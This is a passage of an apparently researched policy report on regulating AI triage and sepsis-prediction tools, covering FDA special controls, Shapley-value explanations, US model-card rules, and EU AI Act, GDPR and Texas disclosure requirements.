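The overall AUC was 0.81. The score was better at identifying patients who already had sepsis (0.84) than at predicting who would develop it later (0.76).

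If a doctor treated only the low category as reassuring, they would still suspect sepsis in 144 of the 151 patients who had it, and in 322 of the 547 who did not. The FDA was concerned that the seven septic patients in the low category might be treated late. It found that none of them had died and one had gone to intensive care within 24 hours.

The score is easy to misread because it runs from 0 to 100 but is not a percentage risk. Only 42% of patients who scored between 67 and 87 had sepsis. In its summary, the FDA warns users not to interpret the score as a probability.

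The validation has other weaknesses. The summary describes the three hospitals as independent of those that Prenosis used to train and tune the software, but a table in the same document lists 180 tuning patients from two of them. Only Beth Israel Deaconess, with 356 of the 698 patients, seems to have had no part in developing the model. Nine of the paper's authors, including the first and last, are affiliated with Prenosis. The study did not test whether doctors make better decisions with the score.

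The ImmunoScore was tested on a harder task than version 2 of Epic's model, so its AUC of 0.81 does not mean that it is the worse of the two. It was tested on distinguishing septic patients from other patients with a suspected infection, while Epic's model was tested on distinguishing them from everyone else, including many people with no sign of infection.

A better comparison uses the same patients for each score. Watson, Updike and López-Espina, who also worked on the Prenosis study, compared the ImmunoScore with NEWS, a simple points score based mainly on vital signs. The ImmunoScore had an AUC of 0.80 for predicting death in hospital, against 0.72 for NEWS. For intensive care admission the gap was smaller, 0.74 against 0.70. A hospital has to decide whether that improvement justifies the extra blood tests and a score that staff cannot calculate by hand.

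### What the bars on the screen mean

Below the score, the screen lists the values that raised it, those that lowered it and those that were unavailable. A red or green bar beside each value shows how much it contributed. In the FDA summary's example, the patient scores 92. A breathing rate of 63 and a systolic blood pressure of 77 raised the score, the patient's age lowered it, and the albumin result was missing. Listing missing inputs is helpful, but the list leaves out anything that isn't one of the 22 inputs.

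The bars show Shapley values, which the software estimates with SHAP, the method TriageGO also uses. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1952 as a way to divide the proceeds of a game among cooperating players. Here the players are the inputs, and an input's Shapley value is its average effect on the score over every possible order of adding the inputs. With 22 inputs there are more than a billion trillion orders, so the software estimates the average from 100 rounds of random sampling.

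The bars need to be read with care because inputs can overlap. Suppose the average score is 20, and either high procalcitonin or fast breathing alone raises it to 50. Together they raise it only to 56, because each gives the model much of the same information as the other.

| Order | Procalcitonin adds | Fast breathing adds |
|---|---|---|
| Procalcitonin first | 30 | 6 |
| Fast breathing first | 6 | 30 |
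| Average (Shapley value) | 18 | 18 |

The two values correctly sum to 36, the difference between 20 and 56. But if the procalcitonin result was a laboratory error and the true level was ordinary, the score would fall by only 6 points, to 50, which is a third of the 18 points shown by the bar. A nurse who doubts a measurement should therefore repeat it and get a new score rather than subtract the bar's value from the old one.

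Shapley values also do not show what is causing the illness. A sedative that slowed the patient's breathing would probably lower the score, but it would not treat the infection. In the FDA's example, a white blood cell count marked as high on the screen lowered the score, although doctors often take a high count as a sign of infection. This may be because the model compares this patient with others who had suspected infections, many of whom may have had higher counts. The Innolitics copy of the summary includes a warning that the bars explain only the calculation, not how much weight a clinician should give each value.

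The bars also don't show whether the score is right. Shapley values always add up to the model's output, even when that output is wrong. For the seven septic patients in the low category, the screen could have accurately shown how the software reached a misleading score.

Prenosis tested the bars in two ways. It added realistic measurement errors to the inputs and found that the contributions stayed fairly stable, with temperature's varying the most. It also trained 30 clinicians, half of them nurses, and later asked them questions about a screenshot over a video call. They could consult the user manual, and all scored above 90%. This is good evidence that clinicians can learn to read the screen. The summary does not describe a test of whether they would notice a wrong score during a busy shift.

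Roche, which markets the product, promotes the display as "fostering trust". The experiments with wrong AI advice give reason for caution about that aim.

### The FDA's special controls

Prenosis obtained authorization through the FDA's De Novo process, which is for types of device with no equivalent on the market. The FDA's order (2024) created a category for software that helps predict or diagnose sepsis and set seven special controls, which later products of the same type must also meet.

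| Control | What the maker must do | Mainly demands |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Clinical testing | Test on representative patients whose data did not train the model, justify the reference diagnosis and performance goals, report results by subgroup and site, and report all adverse events | Evidence |
| 2. Non-clinical testing | Test the effects of measurement errors and missing inputs, whether outputs are reproducible, and whether higher scores mean higher risk | Evidence |
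| 3. Software checks | Verify and validate the software and analyze its hazards | Evidence |
| 4. Human factors | Show that intended users can use the device safely and interpret its results correctly | Evidence |
| 5. Display | Accompany the output with the information needed to interpret it | Explanation |
| 6. Labeling | Describe the data, validation results, groups for whom it may work less well, inputs, outputs, technical requirements and situations in which it may underperform. State that it is not a sole basis for judging sepsis or a way to monitor treatment | Explanation |
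| 7. Monitoring after sale | Track real-world performance, investigate changes and their effect on safety, and have procedures for telling users how well the device currently works | Both |

The explanation these controls require mostly describes the model. The display must summarize the data, report the validation results and describe the inputs and outputs, but no control explicitly requires the maker to show how much each input contributed to a patient's score. A competitor could probably leave out the colored bars and still comply, but it would have to test its model on separate patients.

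The FDA's order lists overreliance on the device as a risk and uses human factors testing, labeling and the display to reduce it. These safeguards are the weakest part of the order if the human factors test covers only whether users understand the screen.

The monitoring requirement may matter more over time. Prenosis plans to check performance at a sample of hospitals every year or once it has data on at least 750 orders. If the incoming data change too much, the company will notify users and withdraw the score from clinical use while it investigates. Its yearly checks will use an automated definition of sepsis that can overcount cases, a reasonable trade-off for a larger sample. Epic's first model had no such FDA requirement, and hospitals had used it for about three years before the Michigan results appeared.

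### HTI-1 and the list of 31 facts

A separate federal rule required disclosure for predictive tools built into health records, whether or not the FDA had reviewed them. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, certifies health record software. Certification is voluntary, but more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified products, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

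The rule known as HTI-1 took effect in March 2024 (ONC's *HTI-1 Final Rule*). It gave developers until the end of that year to provide "source attributes", a set of facts about each tool that people often call an AI model card. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) counts 31 of them for predictive tools such as sepsis alerts. The main items were:

- who developed the tool and who paid for it;
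- its output, intended use and intended patients, and the uses for which it is unsuitable;
- the data behind it, and whether it uses demographic, social or health status data;
- how the developer validated it, and how well it performs;
- its known risks and limits;
- how the developer will maintain and monitor it.

Developers had to give users access to these facts in plain language, on the screen or through a link (HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024)). They also had to manage the tools' risks.

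Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains that the duty applied when a developer supplied a predictive tool as part of certified software. A sepsis model built into Epic's records fits that description, but a tool the hospital bought separately might not have been covered. The model card described the model in general and did not explain individual patients' scores.

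A model card could have made problems with Epic's first model easier to spot by prompting hospitals to ask about the billing codes and antibiotic orders. But Epic's fact sheet already reported the model's performance, and hospitals were still unprepared for the results in Michigan. Disclosure is most useful when someone at the hospital reads it critically and then tests the tool on local patients.

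### HTI-5 and the end of the model card

In December 2025, the government proposed a rule, HTI-5, that would remove 34 of the program's 60 certification criteria and revise seven. One revision would "fully remove" the model card requirements, according to ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* page on the proposal.

The agency argued that the criteria it wanted to cut were already standard in the market, duplicated other rules or impeded innovation. It said the model cards had not been shown to be clinically useful, and it cited the White House's policy of deregulating AI (Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*).

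However, Mondaq's *HHS Proposes Rule to Deregulate Health IT* points out that the requirements were among the only federal transparency safeguards for health care AI. The health department had itself justified HTI-1 by saying that clinicians needed consistent information to judge whether algorithms were fair, valid and safe (Healthcare Finance News' *HHS finalizes interoperability, algorithm transparency final rule*).

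The final version of HTI-5, released on October 26, 2026, removes 14 certification criteria instead of the 34 proposed (Vaidya (2026), in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*). This is a considerable retreat from the proposal, which Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, calls a "sweeping overhaul". The final rule still eliminates the model cards, as Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. The estimated savings of $1.55 billion are for the whole rule, so they do not show what the cards cost. The EHR Association (2026), which represents record-system vendors, welcomed several of the changes but did not mention the cards.

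ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) was published on October 28 and takes effect 60 days later, on December 27, 2026, except for some parts that take effect on January 1, 2027. The model card requirement therefore remains formally in force in early December, but it will end about two years after developers first had to comply.

The agency's argument about clinical utility is convincing for the bedside, where a triage nurse with two or three minutes per patient will not read 31 facts about a model. The cards were more useful to the people who decide whether to buy a tool, which cut-off to use and which patients need extra caution. Two years was also a short time to demonstrate a benefit, so the lack of evidence that the cards helped does not show that they were useless.

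Hospitals with few resources have the most to lose when developers disclose less. According to Wong, Currey and colleagues, health systems commonly adopt sepsis tools without testing them on their own patients. For a hospital with few resources, the developer's description may be the only information available. Hospitals also have a legal duty to check their tools for discrimination, which is harder if a developer doesn't have to disclose whether a model uses race.

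The ImmunoScore's special controls still require disclosure of most of the same facts, so HTI-5 changes little for its users. Users lose more information when a score has neither FDA authorization nor a model card. A hospital that wants such a score can still make disclosure a condition of the contract. It should ask how the developer defined sepsis, whether clinicians' own orders are among the inputs, and how many false alarms to expect at the cut-off it plans to use.

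## Emergency triage under the EU AI Act and data protection law

The European Union is preparing stricter rules while the United States is dropping model cards. The EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, explicitly lists emergency triage as a "high-risk" use of AI. Companies that sell high-risk tools must test and document them, and hospitals must assign competent people to oversee them. Patients can ask what part a tool played in a decision. Most of these duties do not apply yet because a 2026 amendment postponed them to December 2027 for some tools and August 2028 for others.

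EU data protection law already applies. Two recent court rulings on credit scores suggest that a triage score may itself count as a decision if nurses rarely depart from it.

### Why triage is on the list

Annex III of the AI Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas. Point 5(d) covers AI that classifies emergency calls or decides where to send police, firefighters and ambulances first, as well as "emergency healthcare patient triage systems". The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 19, 2026) explains that these systems are high-risk because a badly built one can endanger lives, so they must be accurate and must not discriminate.

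The point is awkwardly worded. Read literally, part of it concerns AI that sets priorities for "dispatching" triage systems, but triage systems are not dispatched. The European Commission repeats this wording but gives AI that prioritizes patients in an emergency department as a clear example of a high-risk system.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the Act means. Consultation on the draft closed on July 23. Secure Privacy, a compliance software vendor, reports in its blog post *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026* that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. It seems not to have appeared by early December.

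### Where the draft draws the line

The draft gives examples on both sides:

| High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|
| Prioritizes patients in an emergency department | Schedules medical appointments |
| Chatbot that triggers emergency care in a medical institution | Estimates healing time to help manage beds |
| Chatbot that rates the urgency of messages to a mental health crisis service | Transcribes emergency calls and picks out keywords |
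| Listens to an emergency call and helps the call-taker recognize a threat to life | Shows rescuers where casualties are and their body temperature, without ranking them |

Broadly, a tool is high-risk if it judges urgency but not if it only supplies facts, so a language model that only tidied up a nurse's note might not be high-risk. But the European Commission would treat several AI components as one system if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person. Wong and Wong's Hong Kong system condenses the note, looks up similar cases and then assigns a category, so all three steps would count as part of the high-risk system. This is sensible because a summary that left out the patient's late period could lead to the wrong category even if the last step worked correctly.

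Keeping a nurse in charge does not change a triage tool's classification under the AI Act. In two of the draft's high-risk examples, a human call-taker makes the final decision. Human oversight is one of the duties that apply once a tool is high-risk. In the US, by contrast, software can fall outside device regulation if a clinician is able to review the basis for its recommendations.

The draft describes the first three high-risk examples in the table as working "without performing clinical assessment" or diagnosis. This is a strange description of triage, which is a clinical assessment. The draft probably includes the phrase because a tool that does assess patients is likely to be a medical device, which the Act covers separately. The examples therefore describe the least typical triage tools, and a language model that suggests an ESI level from symptoms and vital signs does not fit them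 well.

The draft does not discuss a person at home who asks a general chatbot whether to go to hospital, but it does make disclaimers less useful. If a company presents its system as suitable for almost anything, the European Commission would treat high-risk uses as part of its intended purpose. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the company's marketing promotes them. OpenAI's disclaimer about ChatGPT Health might therefore carry less weight in Europe than in the United States. A regulator would still have to decide whether advice to someone at home is emergency patient triage.

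### Exceptions that triage tools can hardly use

Article 6(3) of the Act exempts a tool on the Annex III list if it does one of four limited things:

- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of a human activity that is already complete;
- it detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
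- it prepares material for an assessment.

The European Commission narrowly interprets the second and third exceptions, the two that might cover a tool that gives a second opinion after the nurse has assigned a level. Under the second, "improving" a result must not make it materially different, as moving a patient from level 4 to level 2 would. Under the third, a tool may point out that a decision differs from earlier ones, but it may not work out its own criteria from past cases and propose a new assessment.

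A tool cannot be exempted from high-risk status if it profiles people, meaning that it processes personal data automatically to evaluate something about a person, such as their health. Rating a patient's urgency from symptoms and vital signs seems to fit that definition. If so, any tool that rates individual patients stays high-risk, however minor its role. A tool that looked for odd patterns in last month's triage levels could still qualify for an exemption, provided that it did not also evaluate individual nurses.

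### The route through device law

The second route to high-risk status has two conditions. The AI must be a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by certain EU product laws, and those laws must require an independent organization to assess the product. For medical devices, this organization is called a notified body. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026), EU law requires assessment by a notified body for all but the simplest class of device.

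Under the 2017 Medical Device Regulation, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment must normally be assessed by a notified body, and it falls into a stricter class if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. A tool that suggests triage levels from a patient's symptoms would probably count as such software. The FDA reaches a similar result by considering how much time the nurse has, while the EU rule depends on what the software is for and how much harm an error could do.

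Medical device law requires an outside assessment of triage tools, but the triage entry in Annex III does not. Among the uses listed in that annex, only biometric systems currently involve notified bodies, according to the European Parliament and Council's amending regulation, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The maker of a triage tool that is not a device assesses its own product. A vendor therefore has a reason to argue that its software only orders a queue and so is not a device. That argument might free the tool from the FDA's rules in the United States. In the EU, it would remove the outside assessment, but the AI Act would still apply.

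It is less clear whether a triage device falls under both routes at once. Osborne Clarke reads the draft guidelines as applying both. However, the draft also puts triage tools under Annex III if the device route "is not applicable", which reads more like a choice between the two. Under the amendment, a system can fall under both device law and an Annex III category, in which case its maker must follow the device assessment procedure. The amendment does not make clear which other duties apply.

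The duty to notify patients and their right to an explanation apply only to systems listed in Annex III. If a triage device were excluded from that list because device law also covered it, patients would have fewer rights over the more clinically ambitious tools. The more natural reading is that triage is a listed use even when the tool is also a medical device, but the final guidelines should confirm this.

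### When a hospital builds its own tool

A hospital that buys a triage tool is a "deployer" under the Act, but one that repurposes a general chatbot for triage becomes a "provider" and takes on the maker's duties of testing and documentation (European Commission).

The Act requires the chatbot's original company to cooperate with such a hospital. The amendment specifies that this includes sharing technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. This duty does not apply if the company clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A hospital that ignored such a restriction would still have all of a provider's obligations, but would have no right to the information it needed to meet them.

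### Article 13: what the instructions must contain

Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The system's maker must supply instructions covering, among other things, the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, human oversight measures, and foreseeable circumstances that could lower that accuracy or create risks. Where appropriate, the instructions must also describe the data and the system's performance for particular groups of people (Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the Act with the amendments marked).

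Most of this is a model description, much like the US model card. The nearest thing to a patient-level explanation is a requirement to describe, "where applicable", the system's technical capabilities for providing information relevant to explaining its output. A maker whose tool had few such capabilities could describe them honestly in a sentence. The article does not expressly require the screen to show why a particular woman with abdominal pain received level 3.

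Article 13 also leaves the choice of accuracy measure open. A hospital whose instructions reported only kappa, the measure of agreement, would not know from them how often the tool under-triages. The Act's wider duty to disclose risks to health might also require the maker to report under-triage, but a technical standard that specified the measure would be more reliable.

"Interpret" is also ambiguous when the system is a language model. A nurse can correctly interpret a suggested level 3 as "this patient can wait" and still not know whether the rationale shown beside it influenced the suggestion. An honest provider would warn of this in the instructions and report the results of tests that change one clinical fact at a time.

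### Article 14: what the overseer must be able to do

Article 14 requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is "appropriate and proportionate", the people overseeing a system must be able to do five things. The second column applies each one to a triage desk.

| The overseer must be able to | For an LLM triage tool | What the article leaves open |
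|---|---|---|
| Understand its capacities and limits and monitor it | Know, for example, that it tends to fix on the first complaint | How much a nurse must know, and who watches for slow decline |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Know that agreeing is easy when the tool is usually right | Whether awareness has to change what nurses do |
| Interpret the output correctly | Know what level 3 and "high confidence" mean | Whether a generated rationale counts as an interpretation tool |
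| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Assign another level | How many extra clicks or written reasons are acceptable |
| Intervene or stop the system safely | Switch it off and go back to ordinary triage | Whether one nurse may do so, or only a manager |

The AI Act is one of the few laws to name automation bias, and it rightly makes makers share responsibility for reducing it. But it requires only that overseers be able to "remain aware" of the tendency. The physicians in Pakistan had 20 hours of training on AI, and errors in its advice still misled them. A maker could add a warning to the screen and claim to have complied, even if nurses kept accepting wrong triage levels at the same rate.

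The word "effectively" in Article 14 could support a stricter reading. The article states that oversight is meant to reduce risks to health, so evidence that nurses catch almost none of the tool's errors should count against the design. Article 14 does not set a minimum time per patient or a share of errors that overseers must catch, so a regulator would have to decide how many caught errors are too few.

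The AI Act sets a firmer rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd. With some exceptions, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Requiring two nurses to confirm the tool's suggestion for every patient would slow triage so much that it could do more harm than good, but a hospital could reasonably ask for a second nurse in a few cases, such as when the tool suggests level 4 or 5 for a patient with abnormal vital signs.

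The power to stop the system is useful only if the department can work without it. If nurses have stopped practicing the ESI's four questions, switching off the tool on a busy night may also be unsafe. Article 14 mentions bringing the system to a halt "in a safe state", but the department's ability to keep triaging safely matters more here than the state of the software.

### Articles 26 and 86: staff, notice and explanations

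Article 26 requires the hospital to follow the tool's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The hospital must also monitor the tool, suspend it if it appears to present a risk, and keep the automatic logs for at least six months.

"Authority" and "support" are the most promising words in this list. A nurse has little authority in practice if a manager questions every override, and little support if 30 patients are waiting. The Act defines neither word, so a hospital could decide that a job description and an online course are enough. The amendment also weakened the Act's general duty to train staff about AI. Providers and deployers must now take measures to support AI literacy, but they need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The separate requirement for competent overseers still applies.

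When the hospital uses an Annex III system to make or assist decisions about people, it must also tell them that it is using the system on them. The Act does not specify when or how. A sign in the waiting room, a sentence from the nurse and a line in the discharge papers would reach patients at different points, and someone who arrives unconscious could not take in any of them. Article 26 requires the hospital to inform patients but does not give them a right to refuse. If a chatbot questions patients directly, Article 50 separately requires that it be clearly identified as an AI, a duty that has applied since August 2026.

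Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on a high-risk system's output, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them, and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

Suppose the woman with abdominal pain waits two hours at level 3 and turns out to have been bleeding. Under Article 86, the hospital might have to tell her that a language model suggested level 3 from the nurse's note, partly because no date was recorded for her last period, and that the nurse saw the suggestion before deciding and kept it. That explanation would help her understand what went wrong or make a complaint, but it would come too late to help the nurse choose the right level.

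The article does not define how far a decision must depend on the output to be "on the basis of" it, so a hospital could argue that the nurse relied on the examination rather than the AI output. It also does not specify how much the hospital must explain about the model itself. "The role of the AI system" could require the hospital to say only that the system made a suggestion and the nurse agreed. The hospital can establish this from its own logs, but explaining why the model assigned level 3 is far harder.

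### When a score is already a decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people stronger rights when no human really makes the decision. Under Article 22, a person has the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. A hospital using a triage tool can argue that its decisions are not solely automated because a nurse assigns the final level.

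The Court of Justice weakened that defense in its *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt. After a bank refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA explained the method only in general terms and argued that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the agency could avoid the rules because it did not make the final decision, and the bank could not explain the score because it did not know how it was calculated.

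No court appears to have applied this reasoning to triage, so its application here is an inference. If a nurse accepts nearly every level the tool suggests, the hospital may be drawing strongly on it in the same sense. A triage level that delays treatment for a dangerous condition can also affect a patient at least as seriously as a refused loan affects an applicant.

There are good arguments on the other side. A triage nurse has spoken to the patient and taken measurements, whereas a bank clerk may have little more than the score. The triage level is also provisional, since a physician will later see the patient and can change it. And a hospital usually controls both the tool and the final decision, so there is less risk that two organizations will each say the other is responsible.

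A high acceptance rate alone does not show whether nurses decide for themselves, because a nurse and a good tool will often agree independently. A better test would compare the acceptance rate with how often nurses choose the same level as the tool before seeing its suggestion. Suppose nurses accept 98 of 100 suggestions, but match the tool only 70 times in 100 in a sample of visits where they record their own level first. The suggestion would then be changing the level of at least 28 patients in every 100, and the hospital would find it hard to claim that nurses decide for themselves. If they matched it 95 times, the claim would be much stronger.

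If the ruling did apply, an emergency department would find it hard to comply with Article 22, which allows solely automated decisions only in certain cases and is stricter about health data. The hospital would need suitable safeguards and either the patient's explicit consent or a law permitting the processing for reasons of substantial public interest. Explicit consent is hard to obtain from someone in severe pain and impossible from someone unconscious. For most hospitals, the practical way to comply would be to make sure the nurse's review is more than a formality.

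### What an explanation has to contain

In the second ruling, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check rated her a poor risk. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The Court held that the company responsible must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so a complex formula is not enough.

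The Court suggested that an adequate explanation could tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. In triage, again by inference, the hospital might tell the woman that the tool would have suggested level 2 if the note had mentioned her late period.

TriageGO and the Sepsis ImmunoScore display reasons based on Shapley values. These values do not directly answer the patient's question, because correcting an input can change the score by more or less than that input's Shapley value. To answer it, the hospital would need to change the input and run the model again.

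A language model's generated rationale has a more serious weakness, because it may describe reasons that had no influence on the result, and the Court requires the procedure that was "actually applied". Running the model again on an altered note would give better evidence of what influenced the result, even if nobody understood the model's internal workings. The hospital would have to save the original note and the exact version of the model, and repeat the test several times if the answers varied. Logs kept for only six months would be of little use to a patient who complained after a year.

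The Court also held that a company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's. A vendor in Europe that wanted to keep its thresholds private, as Beckman Coulter does with TriageGO's, could not assume that the authority or court would allow it.

The GDPR and Article 86 of the AI Act partly fill each other's gaps. If the nurse's review is only a formality, the patient may have a claim under the GDPR to know how the tool reached its result. If the nurse made the decision but relied on the tool, Article 86 can still give the patient an explanation of the tool's role. A hospital that denies the GDPR claim on the grounds that the nurse decided independently will find it harder to blame the software when responding to a claim under Article 86.

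### Which date applies to which tool

The amendment appeared in the EU's Official Journal on July 24, 2026, and entered into force three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). It sets these dates for the main high-risk duties:

| Triage tool | Route to high-risk status | Duties begin |
|---|---|---|
| Not a medical device | Annex III | December 2, 2027 |
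| Device that needs no notified body | Annex III | December 2, 2027 |
| Device that needs a notified body | Device law, and possibly Annex III as well | August 2, 2028, or December 2, 2027 if both routes apply |

Most language models that suggest triage levels would probably belong in the last row, the only one without a clear date. The date is August 2028 if the two routes are alternatives, but if both apply, as Osborne Clarke believes, the Annex III duties begin eight months earlier. A vendor would be wise to prepare for the earlier date.

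The amendment did not postpone Article 86, so it has formally applied since August 2, 2026. However, it covers only high-risk tools, and the rules that make a triage tool high-risk are not yet in effect. A patient's claim under Article 86 would probably fail today.

The Act will apply to tools already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date. According to the European Parliament and Council, one unit lawfully sold before that date is enough for this exemption, and the maker can then go on selling the same type and model without new certification. A triage tool that reached its first hospital in November 2027 could therefore be sold to hundreds more without meeting Articles 13 and 14. The exemption also covers deployers, so patients in those hospitals might have no right to notice or an explanation under the Act.

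Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, whether or not they change. Many European hospitals are public, but the Act does not specify whether a public hospital counts as a public authority for this purpose.

This exemption fits language models badly. Replacing the underlying model with a newer one would probably be a significant change, since it could alter every recommendation. A vendor could avoid the new duties by keeping an old model, even when a better one was available. Device law and the GDPR would still apply to the tool.

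### What could still change for devices

The amendment leaves medical devices under the AI Act but lets the Commission reduce the overlap with device law. By August 2, 2027, the Commission must specify which AI Act requirements makers can skip because device law already protects people equally well. It can limit the requirements in Articles 13 and 14, but not those in Articles 26 and 86.

Medical device law already requires manufacturers to reduce errors in use and to provide instructions. Whether that is equivalent to Article 14 depends on how seriously the Commission takes automation bias. A nurse who reads the screen correctly and presses the right button but accepts a wrong triage level has made no error in the usual sense of operating a device.

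In December 2025, the Commission separately proposed changes to device law that would move medical devices to a part of the AI Act where most of its requirements do not apply directly. The amendment made this move for machinery but not for medical devices. The proposal would also revise the classes for software, so some tools might no longer need a notified body. Osborne Clarke still described it as a draft in June 2026, and it does not appear to have become law since.

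If the reform passed in that form, requirements for oversight and explanation of triage devices would depend largely on what the EU later added to device law. Makers would follow one set of rules instead of two. Patients could lose rights that device law has never contained, because it regulates product safety rather than how a hospital explains its decisions.

### The argument over delay

In July 2025, executives of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, called for a two-year pause in the AI Act's main duties. They argued that companies faced unclear and overlapping rules and would fall behind foreign competitors. Companies were also waiting for technical standards. A company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the parts of the Act that the standard covers.

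The bodies writing the standards missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management (European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026). The amendment gives this delay as a reason for the new dates, along with delays in setting up national authorities and the risk of much higher costs.

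Civil society groups replied that the EU was removing protections before anyone had benefited from them. In a joint opinion in January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities also voiced concern about the delay and suggested keeping the original timetable for some duties, such as transparency.

For triage, the industry's argument is strongest on testing. Without an agreed way to measure under-triage, makers could report accuracy figures that hospitals could not compare, and a notified body would have little to check them against. Spending a year or two on a good standard could be worthwhile.

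The argument is much weaker for the simpler duties. A hospital does not need a European standard to tell patients that it uses AI, to let nurses override a suggestion, or to record what the tool suggested and what the nurse chose. Parliament and the Council could have kept the original date for those duties and postponed the rest. Tools sold before the new dates can stay outside the Act until they change, so for some patients the delay will last beyond those dates.

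## What patients must be told: the Texas disclosure law and consent in emergencies

Texas has required health care providers to tell patients when they use AI since January 1, 2026, but does not require them to ask permission. The AI Act will not require European hospitals to tell patients about a triage tool before December 2027. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* notes that Italian law already requires notice whenever AI is used in a patient's care.

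A notice tells patients that a hospital uses AI, and they do not have to agree to anything. Consent to treatment is a patient's permission for care, such as an operation. Consent to research is permission to include the patient in a study, and separate federal rules cover it. The law can require one of these without the others. In Texas, a patient whose nurse uses an AI score may be entitled to a notice, even though the nurse does not need her permission to use it and she is not in a study.

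### Informed consent and its emergency exception

Informed consent is a patient's voluntary permission for a medical act, based on an understandable account of what it involves. The clinician must explain the risks, benefits and alternatives, and the patient must be capable of weighing them. US states differ on how much clinicians must explain, according to *Leveraging law and ethics to promote safe and reliable AI/ML in healthcare*. Some require them to disclose what a reasonable physician would, and others what a reasonable patient would want to know.

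Under the patient-based test, a fact is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would consider it significant when deciding whether to accept a recommended procedure (Spector-Bagdady and London, *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine*, 2025). The use of AI might be material, since many patients say they would think differently about care guided by AI. But the test is hard to apply to triage, because the woman with abdominal pain has no recommended procedure to accept or reject when a nurse takes her pulse. Knowing about the software might change what she tells the nurse, or whether she stays, but neither is a decision about a procedure. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, says in Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025) that current consent doctrine does not necessarily require disclosure of AI in most cases.

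In an emergency, clinicians can treat without consent if the patient cannot give it, delay would risk death or serious harm, and nobody with authority to decide for the patient is available in time. The law presumes a reasonable person would want the treatment. Clinicians cannot use this exception to overrule a patient who is able to decide and refuses.

It also does not cover everyone who comes to an emergency department. About three quarters of patients in the Yale study of TriageGO were at triage level 3, 4 or 5, and most of them could presumably hold a conversation. Many patients at level 2 can too. Pain, fear or a language barrier can make consent harder to obtain, but none of them automatically removes the patient's right to decide.

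### House Bill 149: notice that a provider uses AI

The disclosure duty is in the Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), a chapter that House Bill 149 (HB 149) added to the state's business code. A provider that uses an AI system "in relation to health care service or treatment" must disclose this to the patient or the patient's personal representative by the date the service begins or, in an emergency, "as soon as reasonably possible".

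The ordinary deadline is a date, not a time of day, so a hospital could apparently comply by giving patients a notice when they go home that evening, hours after triage. The emergency clause therefore matters most for patients who cannot take in a notice until the next day or later.

The disclosure must be clear, conspicuous and written in plain language, and it can be a link to a web page. A spoken sentence from the nurse may not be enough by itself. The law does not require a translation, a description of the model or an explanation of why the patient received a particular level.

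A law firm and a medical association differ on which tools the duty covers. Arnall Golden Gregory (AGG) applies it to providers who use AI in relation to care, which would include a score that only the nurse sees (*Texas Requires Providers to Make Disclosures to Patients*). The Texas Medical Association's magazine says it applies when the patient "interacts with an artificial intelligence system" (Pierce (2025), *Physicians Must Disclose AI Use Alongside Existing HIPAA Requirements, Per State Laws*).

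The wording partly supports both readings. The subsection refers broadly to AI used in relation to care, but it takes the content of the disclosure from a rule for government agencies, which must tell people that they are interacting with an AI system. A patient whose nurse looks at a TriageGO score is not interacting with AI, so that statement would be false. Still, the broad reading fits the subsection's opening words better, and Norton Rose Fulbright's *The Texas Responsible AI Governance Act* notes that the law's definition of AI covers more than chatbots. A cautious hospital would give the notice and describe what the tool does.

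### Senate Bill 1188: AI used for diagnosis

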